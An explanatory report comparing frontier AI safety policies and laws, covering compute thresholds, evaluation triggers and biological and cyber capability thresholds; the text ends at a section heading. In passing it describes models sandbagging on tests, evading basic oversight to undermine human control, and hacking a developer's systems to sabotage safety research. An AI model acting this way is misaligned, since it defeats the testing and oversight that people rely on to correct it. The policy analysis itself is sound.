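# How company policies govern frontier AI models: thresholds, testing, approval and access

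## What makes a model "frontier" in company policy

A frontier safety policy is a company's published set of rules for managing severe risks from its most capable AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and at least nine other companies have one. A typical policy lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and sets out how the company will test for them, what protections it will add, and who must approve a release. The earliest policies were voluntary. California and the European Union have since passed laws that require something similar, with their own definitions of which models are covered.

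Most AI tools never come under a frontier policy. For software that sorts invoices or drafts replies to customers, the rules that matter are general ones such as data-protection law, accuracy checks and the supplier's terms of acceptable use. A frontier model has to meet those rules as well. For example, Anthropic's Usage Policy forbids customers to use the company's products for misinformation, incitement to violence or fraud, and the frontier rules in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) apply in addition.

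The additional rules for frontier models cover a much narrower class of harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the threshold at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, uses "catastrophic" for harms on the order of existential threats or the destabilization of global systems.

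Whether a risk falls under a company's frontier policy or its acceptable-use rules is partly the company's choice, and OpenAI and Google treat persuasion differently. OpenAI used to track its models' persuasive ability under the Preparedness Framework. It removed persuasion in April 2025, saying the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm, and left the subject to its general rules on model behaviour, its limits on political use and its investigations of misuse. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes "harmful manipulation" as a risk area, though the company labels its work there exploratory.

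### Some vocabulary

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Whoever has the file can run the model on their own machines without the developer's involvement. This is why documents about weapons and cyberattacks cover computer security at such length. Google points out that someone who obtains or alters the weights may be able to remove protections the company trained into the model or built around it.

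Those protections are called safeguards, or mitigations. They include training a model to refuse certain requests, running classifiers (separate programs that screen questions and answers), watching accounts for misuse, restricting who gets access, and securing the model's weights. OpenAI sorts its safeguards by who would cause the harm. Against a malicious user, the company can rely on refusals that hold up under attack, monitoring that catches the user in time, or vetting that keeps the user out. If the model is misaligned, meaning that it causes the harm by itself, the company might instead argue that the model cannot carry out long tasks alone, that reliable oversight would stop it, or that it has no channel through which to act.

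An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it tends to behave. OpenAI runs automated "scalable evaluations" on every covered model before deployment. It also runs "deep dives", which can involve outside experts or studies in a biology laboratory. Companies don't want to repeat all of this for every minor update, so they need a rule for when a new assessment is due.

Deployment means putting a model to use, whether or not customers are involved. Google defines external deployment as making a model available to someone outside the company, and internal deployment as making it available only to employees. It has a separate category for high-risk internal deployments, such as having a model build the company's security infrastructure or automate machine-learning research. The distinction matters because a company may already be using a model to write code before any customer has access to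 it. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company contains models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely for internal deployment, and adds protection against misuse at scale for external deployment.

The last pair of terms is capability and propensity. A capability is something a model can do if someone makes a serious effort to elicit it, and a propensity is something it tends to do. A model might be able to write working malware but almost never do so unless a user asks. Capability is what matters when the danger is a human attacker, because the attacker supplies the intent, but both matter when the danger is the model's own conduct. The policies reflect this. For its lower, "tracked" level of misalignment risk, Google's rules allow it to accept a model with the worrying capabilities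 if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities that would make them harmful.

A model's propensities can also interfere with measuring its capabilities. OpenAI has a research category for "sandbagging", where a model performs differently on a test than it would under real conditions. Sandbagging makes the measurement of every capability unreliable, so OpenAI's response is either to find a testing method that overcomes it or to assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do.

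### Where the policies came from

According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, METR introduced the idea in 2023 and the first policy appeared that September. In that policy, dated September 19, Anthropic publicly promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which it called "a living document", on December 18. The first version of Google DeepMind's policy is dated May 17, 2024.

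That same month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, agreeing to publish policies of this kind. Four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

Not all twelve policies resemble Anthropic's and Google's, which are built around capability thresholds, or descriptions of dangerous ability. METR found such thresholds in only nine of the twelve. Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's had none. Cohere's framework deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination, so much of it covers risks that other companies leave to their ordinary rules.

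The twelve companies on METR's list include no Chinese developers. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI are all absent, although Zhipu signed the commitment at Seoul. France's Mistral also signed but is missing. Twenty companies made the commitment, so at least eight had not published a policy that METR counted a year and a half later. The list is now a year old, and some of the missing companies may have published policies since.

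Anything written about these policies dates quickly. METR compared version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google's, and both companies have since replaced those texts. Anthropic is on its ninth version (3.4, July 2026) and Google on its fourth (3.1, April 2026). OpenAI's version 2 has lasted longest, since April 2025, but will probably be replaced soon. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way after the company's Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, the higher of OpenAI's two danger levels.

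### The lines that laws draw

Every set of rules needs a simple initial test to decide which models to examine closely. Lawmakers chose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can argue that its model lacks the relevant capabilities, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

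California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a model above 10²⁶ and still be exempt from most of the law.

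The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that met a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, along with some models distilled from them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended act follows California's test, with thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

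OpenAI responded to these laws by writing a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which covers whatever models the Californian and European definitions cover. The older Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds, and when OpenAI (2026) announced the new document, it described the older one as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The two documents also define harm differently. The governance framework includes the risk that a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of casualties.

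### A worked example

Developers seldom publish their training compute, but outsiders can estimate it from two numbers that they publish more often. The usual approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the individual numbers in the weights, and tokens are the word fragments that make up the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Running the model forward over the text takes 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward to compute how each parameter should change takes roughly twice as many, which adds another 4.

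A model with 400 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens would take an estimated 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. That is more than seven times the European threshold and a bit under three-quarters of California's. Its developer would have European obligations for this model but, on compute alone, none in California. The model would cross California's threshold if it were trained on about 42 trillion tokens.

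Small changes to the example move the answer a good deal. The figures below are invented, but none of them is exotic.

| Model | Training operations | EU line (10²⁵) | California line (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion parameters, 30 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | above | below |
| The same model after 3 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning | 1.02 × 10²⁶ | above | above |
| 400 billion parameters, of which 40 billion work on any one token; 30 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | below | below |
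| 30 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens, learning from a larger model's outputs | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | below | below |

The model in the third row uses a common design in which each token passes through only a fraction of the network. The formula includes only the active parameters, so this model falls below both thresholds even though it has the same total number of parameters as the model in the first row.

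### Why compute is a poor proxy, and why lawmakers use it anyway

In distillation, the last row of the table, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model can pick up much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the operations, so regulators who count only the operations in its own training can underestimate it. OpenAI's policy covers distilled models that show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Ordinarily, though, a model that OpenAI distils from one below its High threshold needs no additional safety measures.

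California counts the operations used in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards success. But these operations may add more ability per operation than ordinary training does, which would make the total a less reliable guide to how dangerous a model is. One reason OpenAI gave for revising its framework in 2025 was that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm".

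Training compute totals also leave out the compute that developers and users use after training. A model often does better when it works through a problem at length before answering, has good tools or makes several attempts. Google therefore tries to test its models with suitable scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps) and extra compute at run time, to learn how dangerous the eventual system could be.

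Specialised models can also fall below a compute threshold. A model trained mostly on biological sequences may need far less compute than a chatbot and still be more useful to someone designing a pathogen. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers who are behind the leaders, applies its stricter measures to any model specially trained on chemical or biological data, whatever its general scores. Training methods also improve, so each operation yields more capability, and a model just under a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 2027 will be stronger than one just under it in 2024.

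The best reason to write compute into a statute is that a developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts, and can therefore tell in advance whether the law will apply. It learns what the model can do only afterwards, and only as well as its tests allow. If a law instead covered "models capable of helping to build a weapon", the company's legal position would depend on an evaluation that the company itself designs and runs, and a company that preferred not to be covered could test less thoroughly.

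A high compute threshold also spares universities and small firms without an explicit exemption, because training runs on this scale are expensive. California's revenue test adds to this effect. Anthropic, which favours rules for frontier developers, likewise wants regulators to spare smaller ones an unnecessary burden, according to a footnote in its recommendations for the industry. Wrongly including a safe model has limited consequences, since crossing the threshold obliges a company to look for danger and report on it but does not establish that the model is dangerous. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious error. The European Commission can bring such a model under the rules by designating it, while California has told a state agency to reconsider the definitions every year from 2027.

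### The companies' own triggers

Unlike a legislature, a company can run quick tests on its own model and use the results to decide whether a full assessment is necessary. All three leading developers now do something like this, though their rules differ in what they compare and how much they leave to judgement.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks the company has not already addressed in an earlier report on its safeguards. This includes every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) for internal use only, if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. An old model can come back into scope when conditions change, for instance if OpenAI lets customers fine-tune it or publishes its weights. The Safety Advisory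 Group, an internal committee, decides doubtful cases.

Google defines a frontier model as a general model whose abilities come near to or exceed those of Google's other models. This comparison makes little difference for a company at the front of the field, but it would make the best model of a company far behind count as frontier, however weak it was. Each new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first external deployment, with a possible exception for low-risk releases such as one to a few trusted testers. Later versions from the same foundational training run count as the same model. They get another assessment only if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance, and Google believes that the gain could undermine its earlier reasons for finding the risk acceptable. Google's staff check for this after each round of post-training, the refinement that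 follows the main training run. They look at the model's origin, size and general benchmark scores, and may run a light version of the dangerous-capability tests.

That rule requires both conditions, so a large jump in performance does not lead to a full assessment unless Google also thinks its earlier argument no longer holds. This seems sensible for a model that has become much better at, say, translating poetry. But it also means that the decision to do a full assessment depends on a prediction of what the assessment would find.

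Anthropic formerly used numerical thresholds to decide which models needed comprehensive testing. Its 2025 policy required this testing for any model "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo it. A model qualified if it showed a fourfold increase in effective compute on automated tests in risk-relevant areas, or if it had accumulated six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the official responsible for the policy ordered it.

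Effective compute is meant to credit better methods, which a statute's raw count of operations ignores. It expresses a performance gain as how much more compute the old model would have needed to achieve it. Doubling both the number of operations and the efficiency of the methods therefore gives a fourfold increase. But Anthropic described measuring effective compute as an open research question, and it had no metric for improvements after pretraining, so that half of the rule used elapsed time instead.

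An earlier version of the policy required evaluations every three months. In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) records that it finished one round three days late and says the extra time produced better tests. The company then doubled the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one had pushed its teams to test frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly. The delay was minor, but because the policy set a firm interval, the company had to admit a violation.

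Anthropic's current policy no longer includes the fourfold rule. The company now publishes an analysis of an individual model on release if it determines that the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose main risks it has already analysed in public. The policy does not define "significantly" numerically. For a model in internal use, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic determining that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those of earlier models.

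Outsiders lost less from this change than it might seem, because they had neither Anthropic's compute figures nor its test results and so could never have checked the fourfold rule. An employee or an auditor could have checked it, and for them the new wording is a real loss, since it is hard to show that somebody has misjudged "significantly". Anthropic must still publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model publicly available at the time, regardless of how its capabilities were judged at launch. The requirement is weaker for internal models, which must be included only if their risks significantly exceed those covered in earlier reports or if the company is using them for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

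METR's template keeps the fourfold trigger, alongside a six-month limit, but only as the later stage of a scheme that begins with benchmarks. A developer sets threshold scores on ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, somewhat below the best results of early 2024, and adds lower thresholds on quick tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research. The light regime is enough while its models stay below every threshold, and the full regime applies once a model exceeds any of them. This scheme is easy to administer and to check from outside, but it dates quickly, and thresholds based on early 2024 results are now very low.

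A rule that applies only to significant changes could miss many small ones that add up. The choice of baseline matters more to this risk than the size of each step. Google compares each new version with the last one that received a full assessment, so small gains accumulate until they become material. Anthropic compares a new model with every model whose risks it has analysed in public, and that analysis may appear in a system card, the technical report released with a new model. Each card can therefore raise the baseline a little. Whether this allows accumulated gains to avoid triggering the rule depends on how much analysis the card contains.

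## How dangerous-capability thresholds are written

Most frontier policies include capability thresholds, which are short descriptions of things a model might do, or help someone do, that would call for stronger safeguards. Companies write these thresholds in advance and compare a model with them when they examine it closely. For instance, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

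Compute thresholds like those in the Californian and European laws measure the computation used to train a model, which is a poor guide to what the model can do. A benchmark score is a better guide, but it only records how a model did on one fixed set of questions. For example, one of the scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes from 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. A high score is evidence that the model could help a novice in a real laboratory, which is what the threshold concerns, but experts can disagree about how well the score predicts this.

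A risk threshold is a tolerated probability of harm. Aviation regulators, for example, expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish no such figure for AI. Google requires an "acceptable" level of remaining risk, and OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" it. A simple formula shows how capability and risk are related:

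expected extra harm per year = attempts × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × harm per success

Suppose, with invented numbers, ten people a year seriously attempt a biological attack. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without the model and a 1 in 1,000 chance with it, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The model then adds 10 × 0.0009 = 0.009 successful attacks a year, or 90 expected deaths. If safeguards keep nine out of ten attackers from getting the model's help, the added expected deaths fall to 9 a year.

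A capability threshold covers only how much a model would help an attacker, measured with no safeguards in place. A model can therefore be above a threshold and still pose little risk, which is what a company hopes for when it releases such a model with safeguards. Companies write their rules this way for a practical reason: they can test, at least roughly, how much a model helps, but nobody has a good estimate of how many people would attempt an attack.

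### Working back from the harm

Google analyses the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm. It then sets each threshold, called a Critical Capability Level, at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to make that harm possible.

In biology, the analysis starts with what stops people now. Much of the written knowledge is already in libraries and on the internet, so a model that can only recite it changes little. OpenAI hypothesizes that one of the main bottlenecks for novices is laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and the tacit knowledge that people pick up by doing a procedure and seldom write down. A model that supplies this skill could remove this bottleneck, so the threshold belongs at the point where a model can supply it. For experts who want to make something new, OpenAI expects the bottlenecks to include creative ideas and the design of novel pathogens,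 and its tests for the Critical level are about design.

The method depends on how well the company guesses what keeps novices from causing harm. If novices mostly fail because they can't get materials, a threshold based on laboratory coaching is too low, and the company will restrict a model that adds little danger. The method also provides no threshold for paths to harm that nobody foresaw.

### Which risks get a threshold

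OpenAI sets formal thresholds only for risks that meet five criteria, which it says Meta's framework partly inspired:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI to the harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm.
- Severe: the harm could be large enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.
- Net new: the outcome was not achievable at that scale, at that cost or by that kind of attacker with the tools of, for example, 2021.
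- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI uses these criteria to define three "tracked categories": biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It keeps a second list of "research categories", which includes nuclear and radiological weapons and a model's ability to survive and replicate on its own. Google groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in one domain, abbreviated CBRN. Of these four weapon types, Anthropic's current table includes only chemical and biological weapons.

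The second criterion, that a risk be measurable, is the most debatable. Requiring a measurement makes sense because a threshold can't work as a trigger if nobody can test for it. But the criterion also allows a plausible and severe risk to go without a threshold because the tests for it are poor, and a model could acquire the ability in the meantime. OpenAI partly compensates by attaching some conditions to the research categories. For example, if a model is High or Critical in a tracked category, the company must also consider any ability the model has to undermine its safeguards.

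The first version of OpenAI's framework set its Critical threshold for persuasion at a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI dropped the threshold in 2025. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found its reasons unconvincing, but granted that much of the defence against persuasion has to come from society.

Google has a threshold for "harmful manipulation". A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts, reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale. Google argues against very costly security for such models because the harm would come more slowly and society could defend itself, an argument close to OpenAI's fifth criterion. The two companies seem to agree that manipulation is slower and easier to remedy than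 a pathogen, but Google uses this to justify moderate security, while OpenAI uses similar reasoning to leave the risk out.

### Biological and chemical thresholds compared

A misuse threshold covers who gets help, how much they get, what they would have had without the model, and what harm could follow. How much of the work people still have to do also matters. The table breaks down the thresholds in the policy versions now in force.

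| Threshold | Who gets the help | How much help | Compared with what | Towards what harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and using it | Not stated | Weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Replaces a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 | New weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19, or more |
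| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Meaningful help | Tools available in 2021 | Known threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Enables an expert to develop the threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis without human intervention | Not stated | A highly dangerous novel threat; for the automated route, any regulated or novel biological threat |
| Google, TCL | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift in "reference scenarios" | No generative AI | Attacks with significant but not severe harm |
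| Google, CCL | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift in "reference scenarios" | No generative AI | Additional expected harm at severe scale |

Anthropic's non-novel threshold and OpenAI's High threshold describe nearly the same model, one that could let a near-beginner cause serious harm with an existing kind of weapon. The companies differ more at the next level. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold when it can replace a rare expert, so that a good team no longer needs to recruit one. Anthropic puts the number of such experts in the hundreds. OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model adds to the abilities of an expert the team already has. A model that let the world's best specialist do something unprecedented would reach OpenAI's threshold but might not reach Anthropic's, because the team would still need the specialist.

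Anthropic has changed which actors its weapons thresholds describe. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. The current wording on novel weapons, from May 2026, describes teams that Anthropic considers realistic for real-world attackers.

Only OpenAI includes a separate provision for a model acting without human involvement. A model connected to laboratory equipment would be Critical if it could carry out the full engineering or synthesis cycle for a regulated pathogen, even a known one. Anthropic and Google have no such provision in their weapons thresholds, although such a model would presumably give a lot of help to whoever owned the equipment.

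Google keeps the attacker the same from one level to the next and changes the size of the harm, while Anthropic and OpenAI change the attacker and the weapon. Google defines attackers by their resources and does not mention skill, so a lone virologist with little money would fit the definition. Its framework does not describe the reference scenarios or quantify "severe", which makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

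### Google's lower level

Google added the lower row, the Tracked Capability Level, in April 2026. Until then its framework had only Critical Capability Levels, and its mitigation process required nothing further for a model below them. An earlier update by Google DeepMind (2025) had sharpened the definitions of those levels to focus on the threats that deserve the most rigorous treatment. The narrower definitions left more threats below the critical levels, and the new level covers some of them. It would probably include an attack with a known chemical agent that killed a few dozen people, though Google gives no figures.

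When a model reaches a TCL, Google follows a lighter version of the CCL process. It still develops safeguards and assesses the remaining risk, but it does not have to write a safety case, the structured argument required for a CCL. Google recommends a specific level of computer security for each CCL but none for the TCLs.

Google has so far written two TCLs, the one for weapons and one for "stealth and situational awareness", which concerns the model's own conduct. A model reaches the second if it can discover and use details of its surroundings, and get around basic oversight, well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google has set no lower level for cyberattack or manipulation, though it says it may add more.

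Google's framework also uses alert thresholds, which serve a different purpose from TCLs. Google sets an alert threshold slightly before a CCL, as a warning that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. A TCL marks a smaller harm that deserves attention even if the model never comes near the CCL.

### Cyberattack thresholds

A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

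A model can reach the Critical level in two ways as well. One is to use tools to find and develop working zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker. The model must do this without human intervention, for flaws of all severity levels, in many hardened real-world critical systems. The other is to devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* distinguishes High capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, from Critical capability, which could open unprecedented ones.

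A model reaches Google's one-sentence cyber threshold if it helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to result in additional expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

Testers can largely settle whether a model meets OpenAI's threshold by giving it a hardened system and seeing whether it breaks in. Google's threshold also requires a forecast of harm, and harm depends on how fast defenders find and fix the same flaws. A model that broke into every test system could stay below Google's threshold if defenders with equally good tools fixed flaws fast enough. Google's threshold is closer to what society cares about, but a company that wanted to avoid finding that its model had crossed the threshold could more easily dispute a forecast than a successful break-in.

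Even OpenAI's wording needs interpretation. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. By September 1 it had decided that the model met the threshold. The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) includes attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, in which Astra found unknown flaws and linked them into working exploits. A stricter reader might have wanted more examples before concluding that this amounted to "many" critical systems and "all severity levels". OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation, which delayed its own product.

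Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, cybersecurity was the only category in which crossing a threshold led to safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. If the cyber threshold is too high, those safeguards arrive late, as well as those against hacking. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published when version 2 came out, criticised the cyber thresholds in particular for this reason.

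### Why Anthropic has no cyber threshold

Anthropic's table has four rows: non-novel weapons, novel weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It has no row for cyberattacks, and the policy contains no explanation for the omission. The 2025 version listed cyber operations as an ability to keep investigating but had no formal threshold for them.

The most likely reason is that Anthropic wants the policy to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and most cyberattacks, even very expensive ones, fall short of its definition of catastrophe. A cyberattack could more easily reach OpenAI's bar of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic also says that its Usage Policy and other work address concerns that this policy doesn't cover. Anthropic's choice of scope explains why cyber might rank lower, but not why an attack on power grids or military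 systems would fall outside the definition.

Some cyber risk is covered by other rows. For example, a model that hacked its developer's systems to sabotage safety research would come under misalignment. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the site rud.is, found that cyber was the largest source of change in Anthropic's latest risk report. Cyber had no chapter or rating of its own, but it affected the misalignment rating and the appendices on monitoring and on the security of the model weights.

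Anthropic restricts its models' cyber abilities even though its policy sets no threshold for them. Without one, outsiders have no stated point at which Anthropic considers stronger measures necessary to compare its decisions with. The policy requires each risk report to give the criteria for choosing which threats to assess, and that would be a natural place to explain why there is no cyber threshold.

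### Numbers, and starting from outcomes

Two smaller developers have put numerical thresholds in the policies themselves. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, set one in its AGI Readiness Policy of July 2024. If one of its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems, Magic would put a full system of dangerous-capability tests in place before much further development. Magic used the score as an easy way to tell when its models had become good enough to need proper tests, not as a measure of danger.

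xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 used numbers as conditions for deployment. The system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about subjects such as biological weapons, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. These limits concern how a model behaves with its safeguards on, so they aren't capability thresholds in the usual sense. A company can meet the first by training its model to refuse, however much the model knows. Nor does a low average rate say much about a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 64% of the time, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64. Real attempts are not independent, but attackers do learn from their failures.

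Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 began with a list of catastrophic outcomes. These included the automated compromise, from start to finish, of a corporate network protected to the best current standard, and the spread of known biological weapons to people of low or moderate skill. For each outcome, Meta described threat scenarios that might be enough to produce it. A model was "critical" if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of those scenarios and Meta could not mitigate the risk. Meta would stop developing such a model. A model was "high" if it gave significant uplift but did not make the scenario achievable, and Meta would not release it in that state.

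Like Meta, Google works back from harm. The larger difference is in what Meta's threshold takes into account. The word "uniquely" requires a comparison with every other tool an attacker could use, and the clause on mitigation includes Meta's own safeguards in the assessment. Meta's critical level is therefore partly a judgement about remaining risk, whereas the other companies first decide what a model can do and then consider whether the safeguards are good enough.

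### Two hard cases

A model could plausibly cut a specialist team's work on a weapon from two years to three months, even if it could do nothing without the team. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's assessments, reports that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the threshold for known weapons and could save even experts substantial time.

A model that helps experts build a known weapon faster does not fit either of OpenAI's biological thresholds well, because the High threshold concerns novices and the Critical threshold requires either a novel threat or full automation. If the weapon is new, whether the model meets the Critical threshold depends on whether "enable" includes helping experts do faster what they could have done anyway. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold concerns a team that lacks a leading specialist, so speeding up a specialist's work does not obviously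 count. Google would count the speed-up if the team had modest resources and the expected harm rose enough.

Speed matters in cyberattacks because a faster attacker can hit more targets. OpenAI's High threshold could include this model, since the two kinds of automation it lists are only examples of removing a bottleneck. The Critical threshold could not, because people still direct the work. The thresholds work well for models that let weak attackers do what strong ones can and for models that act alone, but less well for models that make strong attackers much faster. Yet a state programme that works several times faster may be a bigger danger than a few more amateurs.

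A new model with exactly the same capabilities as another company's public model adds almost nothing to what attackers have today. But OpenAI compares the new model with the tools of 2021, Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold compares it with the AI models of 2023, and Google assumes no generative AI. Under each of these baselines, the new model would cross any threshold that the existing model crossed. Under Meta's test it would not be critical, because it would not "uniquely" enable anything.

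Frozen baselines keep two companies from each using the other's model to excuse its own, and they let a company compare models released years apart. But the comparison becomes less realistic every year, as people get used to tools that did not exist in 2021. To address this, Google keeps the baseline fixed but can consider similar public models later, when it decides which safeguards are enough. Those models then don't affect the classification, though they may still lead to weaker safeguards. Anthropic's non-novel threshold has no stated baseline, so it is unclear whether "significantly help" means compared with a search engine or with a competitor's chatbot.

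### How precise should a threshold be?

A precise threshold is hard to loosen, even when a launch is at stake, because insiders and auditors can check it, as they could Anthropic's old fourfold rule. The first version of Anthropic's policy was somewhat like this. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it defined capability levels, required safeguards for each, and committed the company to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

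Vague wording leaves the company to decide whether its own model has crossed a threshold. The thresholds above depend heavily on the terms "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe scale", and a company under pressure to release a model could interpret each of them in its own favor. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem when it says that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

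The main argument for vague thresholds is that numerical ones have quickly become outdated. Magic's limit of 50% on LiveCodeBench was demanding in the summer of 2024, but by January 2025 DeepSeek reported a score of about 66% for its R1 model. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI then had to build a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws. Defining the Critical level as 90% on the original test would have been precise but not very informative.

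In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, reasoning that fixed tests could miss new risks or give warnings at capability levels well below the dangerous ones. Its best tests were also changing too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. In the same revision, it dropped a sixfold buffer that its testing method had required, because the science was not yet advanced enough to determine how large a buffer should be.

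But the difficulty remained after the numbers were removed. When Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026, it reported that its preset levels had been far more ambiguous than it expected. It has since had to revise its threshold for automated research twice, though that threshold contains more numbers than the others.

OpenAI's framework describes the threshold in words, and each system card gives numerical "indicative thresholds" that OpenAI can change as tests become less informative. For the virology questions, OpenAI based the threshold on the scores of 36 human experts, who averaged 22.1%. It set the threshold at 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. OpenAI reported 55.8% for Astra, or 63.1% if refusals counted as correct answers. Astra exceeded the indicative thresholds on three of the four tests for the High level. OpenAI treated it as High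 as a precaution, while noting that laboratory studies might still change that conclusion and that two of the tests might be too easy to keep using.

This seems better than either extreme. The numbers give outsiders something to check, and the description still applies when a test is no longer useful. But OpenAI still chooses both the tests and the limits. For the Critical level in biology, it introduced three new tests along with Astra and set preliminary limits through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, a process it called difficult. Readers learned the limits and Astra's results at the same time, so they could not object to a limit before knowing whether Astra was above or below it. Publishing the limits before testing would take the company little effort and would remove most of that concern.

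OpenAI confirmed in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would rewrite its framework. The rewrite may change its thresholds, although OpenAI still applied the 2025 wording to Astra in September. It has since proposed that developers share a set of thresholds, but the proposal leaves the exact thresholds open. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), one measure would be perplexity, which records how well a model predicts text, used together with other tests. Perplexity is useful because developers can track it throughout training and it has no maximum score for models to reach. But it measures general ability, so someone would still have to work out what level makes a model dangerous in a laboratory or on a network.

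## Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

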